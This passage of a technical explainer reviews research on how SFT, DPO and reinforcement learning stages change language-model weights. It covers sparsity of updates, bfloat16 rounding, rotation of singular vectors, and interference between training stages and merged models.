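The comparison with SFT also changes both the training signal and the source of the text, because the SFT runs used solutions that the model had not written. SFT on the model's own correct answers, again with 13 trained numbers, would show how much of the gap comes from each. Both groups used automatically checked maths, so their results concern RLVR. Judging by the count of bits, a small adapter should also be enough for RLHF, but a combined preference for tone, accuracy and safety may be harder to express through two fixed channels per matrix.

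These experiments show how small a sufficient change can be, but they don't show how ordinary training changes the weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different singular value structure, so equal scores don't imply that the models have learned the same solution.

### Four ways to measure a change

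Researchers who compare the weights before and after a training stage mostly use four measures. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The share of weights changed is the fraction whose values differ. The rank of the change is the number of linearly independent rows in the matrix of differences. Rotation is the angle between the weight matrix's top singular vectors before and after the stage.

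These measures can disagree even for a 2×2 weight matrix. Suppose it has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Change | Size | Weights changed | Rank | Rotation of the main output pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to both diagonal entries | 0.14 | 2 of 4 | 2 | 0° |
| Add 0.1 to the lower-left entry | 0.10 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 2.1° |
| Add 0.05 to every entry | 0.10 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.4° |

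The last change alters every weight but has rank 1, like a typical rank-1 LoRA update, while the first has full rank even though it leaves half the weights unchanged.

### Few weights seem to change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and similar methods, left 68.5% to 96%:

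| Model | Method | Trained on | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | Preference pairs | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | Preference pairs | 95.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SimPO | Preference pairs | 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B | PPO | Maths problems | 80.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | Maths problems | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Problems with checkable answers | 86.0% |

This is some of the best weight-level evidence on preference training, but the table includes no model trained with classic RLHF, which uses PPO and a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The preference models in the table used DPO or the related method SimPO, and the only PPO model was trained on maths.

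The changed weights were spread evenly over almost all the matrices, and the changes had at least 99% of the maximum rank. When two DPO runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, against 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a DPO run, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model matched the old one on 94% of its weights and did slightly better on average in tests.

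Training on a reward or preference signal doesn't necessarily change only a small part of the network. In the same paper, DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% of the weights unchanged, while SFT on a model's own filtered answers left 91% unchanged. So the loss doesn't determine how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the number mainly to how close the training text is to what the model would write. But they relied partly on published checkpoints, so other settings may have differed as well.

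The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance used. A 16-bit weight near 0.0005 can take values only 0.000004 apart, so it can change and still count as unchanged under a fixed tolerance of 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance proportional to each weight and found 54% of the weights unchanged in DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained by GRPO. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the fixed tolerance and found 77% unchanged in the same model. Even under the same tolerance, the results for SFT and reinforcement learning overlap. *Sparsity Curse* lists an SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement learning model with 47%.

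### Small steps and 16-bit rounding

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, studied individual training steps instead of finished models. They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on maths problems using GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the weights the network used in its next computation did not change at all.

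Rounding can hide small weight updates. The network computes with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits, so a step has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's value to change the rounded number. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. The optimizer moves a weight by about the learning rate, here 0.000003, so the rounded weight changes only after about 13 steps in the same direction. Training usually also keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, where the small steps add up in the meantime.

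Multiplying the learning rate by 256 gives the largest weight that a single step is likely to change visibly. The table applies this to the learning rates used for Olmo 3.

| Stage | Learning rate | Largest weight visibly changed in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at its peak | $3\times10^{-4}$ | 0.077 |
| SFT for direct answers | $8\times10^{-5}$ | 0.020 |
| DPO and reinforcement learning | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.0003 |

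In the models Miahi and Belilovsky measured, the median weight had a magnitude between 0.010 and 0.018, and only about 2% to 5% of the weights had magnitudes below 0.0008. If Olmo 3's weights are similar, one pretraining step can visibly change nearly all of them, while one reinforcement learning step can visibly change hardly any.

A rough calculation extends this to a whole run. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning took 450 training steps. If each step moved a weight by the learning rate in a random direction, the typical total would be about 0.00002, half of what a weight of 0.01 needs to change visibly. If every step went in the same direction, the total would be 0.00045, easily enough. With random directions, the 3,400 steps of SFT for direct answers would typically move a weight by 0.005, more than a hundred times the threshold. So SFT at that learning rate would visibly change almost every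 weight even if its gradients were noise.

Two experiments support the rounding explanation. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that the sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are 32-bit numbers, with no gain in performance. Rounding also explains the freezing experiment, since changes too small to alter the rounded weights can't affect the model's answers.

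Many weights therefore stay unchanged mainly because the steps are small and the weights are stored at low precision. This doesn't show that the signal reaches only part of the network. The signal may still contribute indirectly by limiting how large the steps can be. In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. They measured only RLVR, but rounding should have the same effect in RLHF and DPO at similar learning rates, because it doesn't depend on where the gradient came from.

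### Does the shape of the pretrained weights steer the changes?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues accept that rounding makes the weight changes look sparser but deny that it is the cause. They argue that each on-policy step can change the model's probabilities only a little, and that the structure pretraining left in the weights then steers the step away from the strongest channels, where a small change would greatly alter the output. Rounding hides the smallest changes.

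They offer several kinds of evidence:

- **Location.** Five reinforcement learning runs from one model, with different data and methods, changed many of the same weights. In one layer block, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, against 37% to 47% expected by chance.
- **Rotation.** Reinforcement learning barely rotated the main patterns of the weight matrices and left the singular values nearly the same. SFT changed both much more.
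- **Scrambling.** The team rearranged the weights of some layers in a way that left the network's output the same. In those layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance.
- **Selective training.** Training only the weights most important to the strongest channels gave the slowest progress. Training the other weights plus the smallest ones, about 70% of the total, closely matched full training.

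Rounding alone could produce much of this. Small weights change visibly after fewer steps, and runs from the same checkpoint start with the same small weights, so their changes should overlap. Scrambling a layer also changes which positions hold small weights, so the overlap should disappear whether or not rounding caused it. The weights most important to the strongest channels tend to be large, so training only those weights would take longer to affect a network that computes in 16 bits. Rounding can't cause the difference in rotation, but the size of the changes may, since a smaller change to a matrix generally rotates its main patterns less.

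A better test would start SFT and reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint, use the same learning rate and number of steps, and save the weights in 32 bits. Among weights of equal magnitude, those in the strongest channels should still move less than the others if geometry influences the changes, but just as much if rounding is the whole explanation. Scaling the SFT and reinforcement learning changes to the same size before measuring rotation would show whether any difference in rotation is due only to their size.

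Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, come closest to such a test. They studied 12 training sequences from eight model families, with methods that included SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO. In one sequence with controlled data and compute, SFT and reinforcement learning produced changes of nearly the same size and direction. Across all the sequences, the profile of singular values stayed almost identical after every stage, including SFT. Removing the part of the change that only strengthened or weakened existing channels lowered maths benchmark scores by at most 4.3 points in 24 of the 25 cases where training had clearly helped. The exception was a small model trained by SFT on the output of the far larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points and often repeated "Wait" without reaching an answer.

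Qi and colleagues conclude that knowing whether a model was trained with SFT or reinforcement learning isn't enough to predict what its weight changes look like. This weakens the claim that the two methods change separate regions of the network. The geometric account may still be right about typical runs, and it has some support outside RLVR. Two Llama 3 8B models trained on preferences with DPO and SimPO also showed little rotation, and their weight changes mostly fell outside the strongest channels.

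### Does a later stage overwrite an earlier one?

Every stage changes the same weights, so a later stage could in principle erase what an earlier one taught. This is unlikely when reinforcement learning comes last, because it changes the weights by a relatively small amount. In Qi and colleagues' training sequences, the change from reinforcement learning after SFT was between 0.004 and 0.17 times the size of the total change since pretraining. Banaei and colleagues also found that 89% of a faint midtraining effect survived SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

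Weight changes differ in direction as well as size. The cosine of the angle between two changes is 1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and 0 if they are orthogonal, meaning that moving along one makes no progress along or against the other. Qi and colleagues found cosines close to zero between the changes made by SFT and those made by the reinforcement learning that followed it. A cosine near zero means little by itself, because two random changes to a matrix with 16.8 million weights typically have a cosine of only about 0.0002, so the researchers compared each of the twelve training sequences with chance. Six had a cosine significantly below zero, so the later stage slightly reversed the earlier one. Three were weakly positive, and three were indistinguishable from chance. The changes were more alike when SFT and reinforcement learning started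 separately from the same base model.

Orthogonal changes can interfere. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, both equal to 1, and the right output is 2. One training run doubles the first weight and another doubles the second. The two changes are orthogonal, and each run gives the right output, but adding both changes to the original weights gives an output of 4.

Something similar may happen when developers merge separately trained models by combining their weight changes. Wu, Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning runs on maths made nearly orthogonal changes, yet merging two of the resulting models lowered accuracy on GSM8K below the pair's average. Merging two SFT models raised it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had more success in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model on different subjects, and the merged model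 roughly matched the single-subject ones. They also chose carefully which tasks to combine and how to train each one. The two studies differ in several ways, but the example suggests one possible reason for the contrast, which is that combining two runs on the same skill can overshoot, while this is less likely with runs on different skills.

### When SFT follows reinforcement learning

Running SFT after reinforcement learning harms performance more than running it before. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, cite evidence that the drop is substantial. They found that SFT changed the weights in every layer much more than reinforcement learning did, and propose that these large changes overwrite the smaller ones.

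Yuan and colleagues also tested how much each method depends on keeping all its weight changes. After training with the same learning rate and amount of data, they undid a random half of the changes. The average score on reasoning tests fell from 35.5 to 29.9 for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but only from 29.3 to 28.4 for the SFT model. Reinforcement learning thus seems to make smaller changes with less redundancy. To protect those changes, they alternated the two methods and, during each round of SFT, froze the weights that reinforcement learning had changed most. They also limited SFT to questions the model usually got wrong and to tokens it was uncertain about. This approach outperformed earlier combined methods with far less data. They note that if reinforcement learning made the larger changes, it might instead cause the model to forget what it learned from SFT.

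Zhu, Jin and colleagues compared training on subjects one after another with training on all of them together. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| SFT, one subject at a time | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| SFT, subjects mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| GRPO, one subject at a time | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |
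| GRPO, subjects mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |

The average size of the weight change for a single subject was 7.4 with SFT and 0.03 with GRPO. The cosines between the changes for different subjects were also much larger in absolute value with SFT, at around 0.1 or more, compared with about 0.00001 with GRPO.

Part of their explanation is that the advantages within a GRPO group add up to zero. If all eight answers to a question begin with "Let's solve this", their effects on the probability of that opening cancel exactly. SFT raises the opening's probability every time it appears in a reference answer, whatever the subject, so different subjects can produce changes in a shared direction. The same cancellation happens in DPO when both answers in a pair begin with the same words, because the loss subtracts one log-probability from the other. Cancellation explains why the weight changes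 differ in direction, but they also differ in size by a factor of about 250, and a much larger change can do more damage in any direction.

Both studies used automatically checked answers, so they don't show how much later SFT would damage what a model learned from human preferences. The table also shows that SFT doesn't always do damage. It improved all four subjects when they were mixed, because each batch could include examples that pulled the shared weights back towards the other subjects. Mixing pretraining text into PPO served a similar purpose in InstructGPT.
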